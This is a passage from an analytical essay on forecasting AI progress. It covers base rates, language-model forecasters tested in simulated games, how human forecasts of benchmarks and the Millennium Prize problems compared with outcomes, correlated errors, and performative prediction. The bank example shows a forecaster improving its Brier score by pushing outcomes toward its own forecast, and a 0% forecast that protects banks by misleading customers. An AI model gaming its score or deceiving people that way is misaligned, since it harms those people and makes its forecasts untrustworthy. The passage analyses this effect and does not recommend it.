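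Causal reasoning can improve on a base rate because the base rate can leave out the most important thing a forecaster knows. Laplace took recorded history to be about 5,000 years long, and his rule would give a 2% chance that the sun will fail to rise at some point in the next century. Anyone who knows how the sun works can make a far better estimate. At the end of 1968, eleven years after the first satellite, nobody had landed on the Moon, so the rule gave about an 8% chance of a landing in 1969. But astronauts had just flown around the Moon, and NASA had a rocket, a landing craft and a schedule, and it landed astronauts there that July.

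Supporters of base rates can reply that the Moon landing is an example chosen with hindsight. Physicists in the 1950s also had a sound explanation of how nuclear fusion could generate electricity, but no power station used it in the following sixty years. A fair test of causal reasoning would include every project with a convincing plan, even those that failed, and the share that succeeded would itself be a base rate.

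Causal reasoning also works only if the forecaster has thought of the right cause. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that observers of AI, including specialists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not foresee the rise of language models. Evidence can't raise the probability of an outcome the forecaster hasn't considered. The article still warns against giving up on probabilities, because alternatives such as scenario planning may rely even more on knowing what is coming.

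The best reply from the causal side is that choosing a reference class requires thinking about causes. Someone who compares AI with the steam engine has already assumed that the two affect the economy in similar ways, and the comparison could fail as the one between winter storms and tropical cyclones did. This is a strong argument against treating base rates as neutral, but they are still useful because a forecaster can name the reference class in advance and let others check the count, which is much harder to do with a causal explanation.

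A forecaster could in principle combine a prior probability with evidence from recent progress in AI. Davidson's calendar-year version gives a 2.6% probability of AGI in the next ten years, or odds of 0.027 to 1. If the recent progress is 20 times as likely in a world where AGI will arrive within ten years as in one where it won't, the odds rise to 0.54 to 1, and the probability to 35%. With a factor of 3, the probability would be only 7.5%. Most of the dispute is then about the size of this factor, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

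### How AI forecasters handle rare and conditional events

AI forecasters often start from base rates, as in the forecasts about the Gulf of Mexico and respiratory infections, and this usually improves their scores. *Hurdles* warns that human forecasters who practise on short-term questions may learn that things change more slowly than people expect, which could mislead them on longer-term questions. The same could happen to AI systems, since their developers mostly test them on questions that resolve within months, but the article offers no data on this.

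Simulated worlds offer a partial test, because researchers can replay them to find out how likely an event was. In their November 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, an open-source version of the game SimCity. They let 15 cities develop without a mayor, paused each twice, and continued it 1,000 times from each pause. They then asked 24 language models about events such as disasters over the next three to ten game years. On 940 questions, the true probability was above zero but no more than 5%.

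Every model overestimated the probabilities of these rare events. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Stronger models overestimated less. Of the 24 models, 16 did better than a rule that used the frequency of the same event in other cities. The results were similar in Freeciv, where the true probabilities averaged 2% and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

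This seems to contradict the idea that AI forecasters dismiss unlikely events, but it comes partly from how Lee and colleagues selected the questions. They chose them by their true probability, which no forecaster could see. Suppose two questions look identical in the report, but the true chances are 2% and 28%. A sensible forecaster gives both 15%, and a test that keeps only the first makes the forecast look far too high, which is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma. The events were also rare rather than unprecedented in kind, and the report for each city listed its earlier disasters.

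The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did worse on conditional questions. Alexander writes that the models seemed not to fully understand what such questions meant. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, and the institute is preparing a new test.

Conditional questions are also easy to confuse with causal ones. Suppose unemployment is usually higher in years when firms adopt AI quickly. AI may be replacing workers, or firms may be adopting AI to cut costs during recessions that would have raised unemployment anyway. The conditional forecast is the same in both cases, but a government deciding whether to slow adoption needs to know which is true. Alexander suggests that an AI system could make separate forecasts for every combination of the other relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is impractical for people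 but practical for software. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

In a simulation, researchers can change one thing and see what follows. In a pilot in their June paper, Lee and colleagues switched one Freeciv civilisation's government to a republic and asked models to forecast the result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 on questions with an added condition that changed nothing. With the real change of government, its score worsened to 0.360. The conditional wording therefore didn't cause the worse score, at least for this model.

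The November paper included a larger test of ordinary conditional questions. The models forecast an event in Freeciv, received one true fact about what happened after the game was paused, and then forecast the event again. When the fact should have shifted the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the shifts were often the wrong size, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

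The models' starting forecasts caused most of their error. Their average error, measured as the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, was 0.119 after they learned the fact. A forecaster that knew the event's true probability beforehand and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. A rule that used the event's frequency in other games and ignored the fact scored 0.064, better than any of the models.

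The models did better at forecasting how a vaccine would change a simulated epidemic. All 23 that answered every question beat a rule that ignored the vaccine, and stronger models were generally more accurate (a correlation of +0.67). The prompt described how the disease spread and stated that the vaccine cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%, so the models could work out the effect. In Freeciv, they had to judge how much one fact mattered. Questions about transformative AI are closer to the Freeciv case, because nobody can provide a comparable figure for its effect.

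Researchers can also look for errors without waiting for an outcome. Lee and colleagues propose checking whether a model's conditional forecasts are consistent with one another, though consistent forecasts can still all be wrong. Suppose a system gives a 20% chance that AI will do most office work by 2035, a 40% chance of high unemployment if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Its overall forecast for high unemployment should then be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. If its direct forecast is 6%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, and the system may be leaving the AI scenario out of its ordinary forecasts.

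## The record of forecasts about AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress have now resolved, so they are the closest available test of whether forecasters miss the changes that AI brings about. Almost all the published forecasts came from people rather than AI systems. These forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve, but they were more accurate about the wider economy, where they predicted that AI would have little effect, as has been the case so far.

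### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. The forecasts came from superforecasters, AI experts, the public, the leaders of AI companies and Todd. Several of the numbers come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

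Two of the questions concern the benchmarks FrontierMath, which covers research-level mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which covers difficult programming. A third uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
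|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
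| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had not expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath until 2030, so it came more than three years early. Most other panel members expected even less progress on both benchmarks. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

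The comparison is informal, because Todd mostly sets central forecasts beside outcomes without using a proper scoring rule, and chose what to include after seeing what had happened. The article also covers Todd's own five formal forecasts, of which three were within the stated range and two were much too low. One of the three, a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

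In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was clearly too low, but on a test this small, solving a few more problems can look like several years of progress.

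### Famous mathematical problems

The most striking miss was a forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem of this kind around 2054.

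AI solved a Millennium Prize problem 21 months later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard description of moving fluids, break down in some cases. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company assigned all six remaining problems to an unreleased model on September 1. Up to 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours, and OpenAI announced the proof on September 8. Even people with access to the model did not foresee the result a week ahead; Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

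The 28 years between 2026 and the median forecast of 2054 are a poor measure of the forecast's error, because a median gives little information about the chance of an early solution. A forecaster who assumed the same chance every year, and a 50% chance by 2054, would have given about 4% to a solution by September 2026. Alexander says leading forecasters gave a similar figure, 5%, in summer 2026 for a solution that year. Todd had given 7% for a solution by December 2027.

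Alexander attributes the 5% to "top human and AI superforecasters" but gives no source, so it is unclear who made the forecast, how many AI systems took part and what would have counted as a solution. The closest public forecasts were on different questions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish its proof. In mid-2026, the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030, but only 17 people had answered.

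LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered. The median probability for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 on a question that counts a mathematical problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. He explains that the 2027 figure is low partly because the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published.

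The Clay Institute can't recognise a proof from September 2026 before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve to No. Mayland's 2% will then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. If Todd's 7% was a forecast for the same question, it will score well too. The Institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would make the 2030 question resolve to No as well. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that AI-assisted work had solved several of the problems by early December, but no one had claimed a prize for them. Scoring forecasts by official resolutions could therefore give good scores to forecasters who failed to predict a major surprise.

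Forecasters were less wrong about whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem before people did. In November 2025, 230 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the probability at 38%. Many of them evidently thought it quite possible, but probably expected it to take a long time.

A few people predicted an early solution. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Another company solved one about 20 months later. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the progress in mathematics in July 2025, a forecast that the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". But picking out the people who were right is the forecaster's dilemma again, and these two successes don't show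 how often such bold forecasts fail.

### Superforecasters on AI since 2022

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress before the period that Todd examined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest to predict how well AI would score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022. Forecasters expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model reached about 50%. Forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, although AI experts underestimated it even more.

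A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
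|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, so the superforecasters' less accurate forecasts on AI don't seem to reflect a general lack of skill. The superforecasters may have given too much weight to how slowly most things change, while the experts knew more about where AI research was heading.

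The gap between superforecasters and experts has since closed, and on some questions it has reversed. The two groups' medians were almost identical on LEAP's Millennium question in 2025. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. People can evidently revise their views of AI after a run of surprises, but in this case it took years.

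Superforecasters may still be more sceptical than specialists in forecasting AI that progress will speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which both groups estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Superforecasters gave 8% and the specialists gave 20%. The estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The outcome isn't yet known, so the superforecasters' lower estimate can't be counted as another mistake.

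### Forecasts that held and forecasts that came too early

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". These successes matter because the claim about transformative AI concerns its effects on society, and benchmark scores are only an early sign of those effects. But a forecaster unable to recognize regime change would also have predicted no change, so these successes don't show whether the same people would notice when the economy does start to change.

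*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, which covers an earlier set of questions, found that forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, though chance could explain that. Their average log score was 0.70, much worse than the 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. AI questions therefore seem hard in general, as well as prone to one kind of error.

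Participants in the 2022 tournament expected too much progress on climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. Because the same people underestimated progress on AI, their errors are hard to explain by a general tendency to expect little change.

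Some well-known forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, calculates that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

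Company leaders also tended to predict advances too early. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it would have been better to expect it in six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges such forecasts more harshly, counting only one of five settled predictions as correct, the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include forecasts that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site is anonymous and deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't represent company leaders in general. It also counts a prediction that comes true four months late as a miss, while Todd would treat it as nearly right.

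Skill at predicting AI's capabilities may not help much in predicting its consequences. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Kokotajlo. The technical predictions mostly came true, while most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo argues that forecasters earned their reputations by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and that this method is little help in predicting elections, laws or public opinion. If those now shape the course of AI more than technical progress does, a forecaster's good record up to 2026 is weaker evidence of how accurate they will be over the next few years.

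### Why forecasts of capabilities were too low

One explanation is that forecasters expected a return to an older, slower trend. AI progress sped up around 2024, and Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, found that extending the existing trend in September 2024 would have given a forecast only slightly too low. The large errors therefore came from expecting slower progress than the trend.

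LEAP's forecasts of the METR time horizon fit this explanation. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, roughly the long-run rate METR first reported in 2025. Todd's forecast of 6 hours implies a doubling about every four months. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

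Forecasters can also misread benchmark scores by thinking in percentage points. If scores grow by a constant factor each period, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who has seen the first rise and expects another 2 points will predict that a score of 10% will next reach 12% rather than 20%. Scores can't keep multiplying because they can't exceed 100%, but forecasters can multiply the odds of a correct answer instead.

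The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two points gives 66% for September 2026. The odds of a correct answer rose from 0.02 to 0.67 over the same 13 months, and the same monthly growth gives odds of 7.4 by September, or a score of 88%. The actual score was 94%. This calculation uses the end-of-2025 score, which nobody had when Todd made the forecast in 2025, and one benchmark can't prove that the method works in general. But it does show that extrapolating scores instead of odds can make a forecast more than 20 points too low.

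Base rates are the third likely cause. Mayland noted that the seven Millennium problems had been open for an average of about 100 years and that mathematicians had solved one of them. That is one solution in roughly 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the chance of a solution is just under 1% a year, or about 4% over five years. Counting one solution in the 25 years since the Clay Institute announced the prizes gives about 18% over five years, close to the panel's median for 2030. Mayland thought that count was misleading because the problems are much older than the prizes.

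His forecast of 40% for 2030 was therefore about ten times what his preferred base rate implied. The main reason was Hassabis's statement, so he had to judge whether the head of an AI company was a reliable source. Forecasters are usually right to discount such statements, because companies have an interest in exaggerating, but doing so here would have meant ignoring one of the few pieces of evidence that the base rate no longer applied.

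Todd reports having corrected the errors about trend and scale by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since. This is encouraging, but it covers less than a year and is Todd's own assessment. Following the latest trend isn't a safe remedy, since it fails badly when fast growth stops. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters beat neither a rule that extended current trends nor one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where both rules do well.

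### What is known about AI forecasters

The evidence above is about human forecasters, and there is little direct evidence about AI ones. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI every year, but he links to Todd's list of failures, which doesn't score any AI forecasters. ForecastBench and FutureEval do not seem to have published separate scores for questions about AI progress. They would have little to score anyway, because AI systems only reached the level of top human forecasters in 2026.

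The closest large test covers science in general. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six language models. For advances after their knowledge cutoffs, all six models predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4, 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35.9 months for GPT-4o. One question asked when researchers would find a particular way to make opioid painkillers work better without increasing certain side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029, but the result had come out in December 2025.

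Selection alone could produce most of GPT-5.4's error, which looks like the error that people make about AI. The date questions included only advances that had already happened. GPT-5.4's training data ends in August 2025, so every later advance in its test arrived within about seven months of that date. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an advance is equally likely to come at any time in the next two years. The best single guess is 12 months ahead. The advances that come in the first seven months take 3.5 months on average, so this sensible guess appears 8.5 months late on average.

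It can't explain the differences between models tested on the same events. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both have cutoffs before 2024, so they answered questions about the same advances, yet Llama was 4.9 months late, about 31 months less than GPT-4o. Something about the models, or how they respond to such questions, must account for that gap. Both are old models, and neither had a scaffold.

GPT-5.4 correctly answered 49.1% of yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a certain date, while always answering No would have been correct 57% of the time. This is evidence that the model had little skill, but not that it consistently underestimated progress. When Wu and colleagues let models search for information from before the cutoff, the forecasts improved but remained poor.

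*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which Claude predicted how well other AI systems would do on benchmarks. Claude ranked 77–80% of pairs of systems correctly. It was less accurate on systems released after its training data ended, though still more accurate than a ranking by release date. A simple statistical model that used only features of the systems' names lost about as much accuracy, so newer systems may just be harder to rank. Ranking accuracy also doesn't show whether predicted scores are too low overall, because a forecaster that underestimated every new system by 20 points could still rank them all correctly.

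The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The blogger doubted that such systems are good at questions this unusual, but the question hasn't resolved, so nobody can say yet whether the numbers are too low.

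In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, says that one of the best human forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to AI systems on ordinary near-term questions. But the forecaster expects to have a huge edge in a world with transformative AI, because the systems learned from things that have already happened. Schwarz expects AI to learn the imaginative thinking needed to forecast such a world as well. He concedes that this is hard to test, and adds that people aren't particularly good at imagining transformative AI either.

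AI forecasters could inherit the human errors. They learn from text in which people reason from base rates, and many of them adjust their forecasts towards those of human crowds. But they can also read all the recent benchmark results and fit a curve to them in seconds, which might keep them from expecting a return to an old trend. Giving the best systems the LEAP questions on the same day as the human panel would show which tendency is stronger.

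### Twenty misses or one

Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasting AI is a special problem. The long list of missed forecasts is weaker evidence against their view than it seems, because questions about AI all depend on the same underlying driver, so twenty misses may reflect a single error.

The strength of the evidence from the 2022 tournament depends heavily on whether its four AI results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. If all four instead depended entirely on how fast AI improved, so that any world with a gold medal at the Olympiad also had the three benchmark scores, the chance of all four is the chance of the gold medal, 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the chance rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 12. The superforecasters were still rather unlucky if their forecasts were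 sound, but 1 in 43 is far weaker evidence against them than 1 in 32,000.

A simple model gives the same result for larger sets of questions. Suppose that forecasters have no bias, so that each outcome is equally likely to be above or below their median. Each outcome differs from the forecast by the sum of two surprises:

surprise on question i = Z + eᵢ

Z is how much faster AI improves than expected and is the same for every question, while eᵢ is specific to each question. Both come from the same bell curve centred on zero, so the correlation between any two questions is 0.5.

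If the 20 questions were independent, the chance that every outcome is above its forecast would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. In this model, every outcome is above its forecast if Z is larger than all 20 values −eᵢ. Since all 21 numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, and the chance is 1 in 21. Unbiased forecasters would therefore underestimate AI progress on all 20 questions nearly 5% of the time. They would underestimate it on at least 16 questions 24% of the time, compared with 0.6% if the questions were independent.

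Adding more questions hardly helps. The number of independent questions that would give as much information about the average error as n correlated ones is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two questions. With ρ = 0.5, 20 questions are worth 1.9 independent ones, and 1,000 questions are worth 2.0. Nobody has measured ρ for questions about AI. If it were 0.2, 20 questions would be worth about four.

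Correlation between questions doesn't excuse every miss. Forecasters who know that AI might improve unusually fast should allow for it in their range for each question. If outcomes fall far outside those ranges, the forecasters were either overconfident or very unlucky, however closely the questions are related. Correlation also can't explain why forecasters would make the same error again after seeing the results. A repeated error requires either a lasting fault or a new surprise in the same direction.

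Adding periods therefore strengthens the evidence much more than adding questions. If forecasters have no bias, AI progress should beat their expectations in about half of all independent periods. Progress would then beat expectations in five periods out of five only 1 time in 32, or 3%, so such a run would be reasonably strong evidence of a systematic error. If forecasters usually underestimate progress but overestimate it in one period out of five, a test that counts these periods needs about 16 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% level.

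The record of human forecasts contains perhaps three separate periods, ending in 2022, 2023 and 2026. The 2022 tournament overlaps with them, so it doesn't clearly add a fourth. Three misses in the same direction would happen by chance 1 time in 8. Even these periods may not be fully independent, because the same advances in language models drove much of the progress in all of them. With one-year forecasts, collecting five new periods would take until the end of 2031, provided that each year's surprise was independent of the last. AI forecasters at today's level have been tested over less than one full period.

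## When AI systems both cause the change and forecast it

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts about the economy and AI can change what they predict, because people react to them. AI systems can also change the outcome, since they now do part of the research that improves AI. Similar systems may also make similar errors, as three AI weather models did when they missed the same records. If so, adding more of them, or using one to check another, protects against surprises less than it seems to.

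### The Lucas critique

Economists encountered this kind of feedback long before AI. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment changes only when inflation surprises people:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

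Suppose inflation has varied around 2% for decades, and people expect 2%. In a model fitted to this record, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government relies on this relation and decides to hold inflation at 6%, and the model predicts that unemployment will fall from 5% to 3%. The prediction is right at first, but the policy changes what people expect. Once they expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and the fitted relation no longer holds.

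Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use these to predict how people would respond. This can help with a new tax or interest rate, but transformative AI would change the technology itself.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast can also cause the change directly. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general form. Let θ stand for a forecasting model, D(θ) for the pattern of outcomes that follows when people use it, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on an outcome z. The performative risk is the average loss on the outcomes that the model itself helps to produce:

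PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that follow from its own use. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the outcomes that follow from its own use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

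Take a group of similar banks, with invented numbers. Each has a 10% chance of failing this year if the published forecast is 0%. Every percentage point in the forecast adds 0.6 points to that chance, because worried customers withdraw their money:

chance of failure = 0.1 + 0.6 × forecast

A forecaster trained on earlier banks first predicts a 10% chance of failure, and that forecast raises the actual chance to 16%. After retraining on the new failures, it forecasts 16%, and the chance rises to 19.6%. The next round raises the chance to 21.8%. The forecasts eventually settle at 25%, where they stay because 25% of banks fail when the forecast is 25%.

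A forecast of 0% gets a better score than the stable forecast of 25%, even though 10% of the banks still fail when the forecast is 0%. For a forecast p and a true chance t, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (p − t)² + t(1 − t). Normally the forecaster can affect only the first term, but here t depends on p, so it can also improve its score by making the outcome more predictable. The stable forecast scores 0.19, while the 0% forecast scores 0.10, the lowest possible in this example.

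If the starting chance were 30% instead of 10%, the stable forecast would be 75%, but the best-scoring forecast would be 100%, which would make 90% of the banks fail. The Brier score is not a proper scoring rule when forecasts affect outcomes, because it can reward a forecaster for saying something false. Harford cites a remark by the writer Carissa Véliz that fits this case: nobody can be certain where a person will be tomorrow without forcing them to be there.

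Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warned that stable models can be far from optimal and looked for conditions under which developers can find the optimum directly. But whether that optimum is desirable depends on the loss being minimised. A developer who minimised the number of failed banks instead of the Brier score would always forecast a 0% chance of failure, which would protect the banks by misleading their customers.

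A good track record does not reveal any of this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality nobody can refute from the data it induces. Anyone who checks the 25% forecast finds perfect calibration and no sign that the forecast caused 15 of every 25 failures. Detecting that effect requires comparing the outcomes with what would have happened under another forecast, which is why *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls optimality counterfactual.

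### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining approaches a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far outcomes move when the model changes by one unit, γ how strongly the loss curves around its lowest point, and β how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model changes. For the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires ε to be below 1. In the bank example ε is 0.6, and each round of retraining shrinks the gap to 60% of its previous size. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the performative risk can be concave even when this condition holds. The bank example is such a case, which is why the best scores were at 0% and 100%.

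If each point of forecast added 1.2 points to the chance of failure, the same retraining would produce forecasts of 10%, 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%. When a higher forecast instead reduces the outcome it predicts, forecasts can swing back and forth. Suppose an epidemic would cause 2,200 cases if nobody expected any, and each forecast case leads people to take precautions that prevent 1.2 cases. A forecast of 1,000 would come true. But if each new forecast equals the last case count, a first forecast of 1,100 leads to 880 cases, a second forecast of 880 leads to 1,144, and the forecasts move further from 1,000 in every round.

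A prediction of rapid AI progress may attract money for chips and research, which makes the prediction more likely to come true, while a prediction of disaster may lead governments to impose limits that prevent it. Scores can mislead when a forecast changes the outcome in this way. If one system gives a disaster a 60% chance, a government acts on the warning and nothing happens, the system's Brier score is 0.36. Another system that gave 5% gets a better score of 0.0025, though it may have been badly wrong about what would have happened without the warning. A forecast conditional on the government doing nothing would avoid this problem, but nobody can score it once the government has acted.

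### AI research done by AI

AI systems also affect what they forecast by doing AI research themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

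By a rough calculation, if such tasks made up all research and agents did their share instantly, handing over 23% of the work would speed research up 1.30-fold, and handing over 46% would speed it up 1.85-fold. A forecaster that extended the March pace would then underestimate progress at the October pace by about 30%.

The true effect could easily be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results, and experiments still take computer time. It could also be larger if agents run many experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the figures. According to Udinmwen, the company still describes people as central to AI development.

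Even so, agents now do enough AI research that progress partly depends on how good AI already is. Trends fitted to the years when people did nearly all the research reflect little of this feedback. Progress won't necessarily speed up, because the remaining improvements may also be getting harder to find. An AI forecaster has to weigh these two effects with little data on either.

### The limits of averaging

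Averaging many forecasts helps because errors in different directions cancel. If each of n forecasters has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding forecasters shrinks the second part but leaves the first unchanged. The table shows the variance of the average forecast as a share of a single forecaster's variance.

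| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 274 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With a correlation of r = 0.6, 274 forecasters provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that to two. The same arithmetic limits how much we can learn about one forecaster from many related questions.

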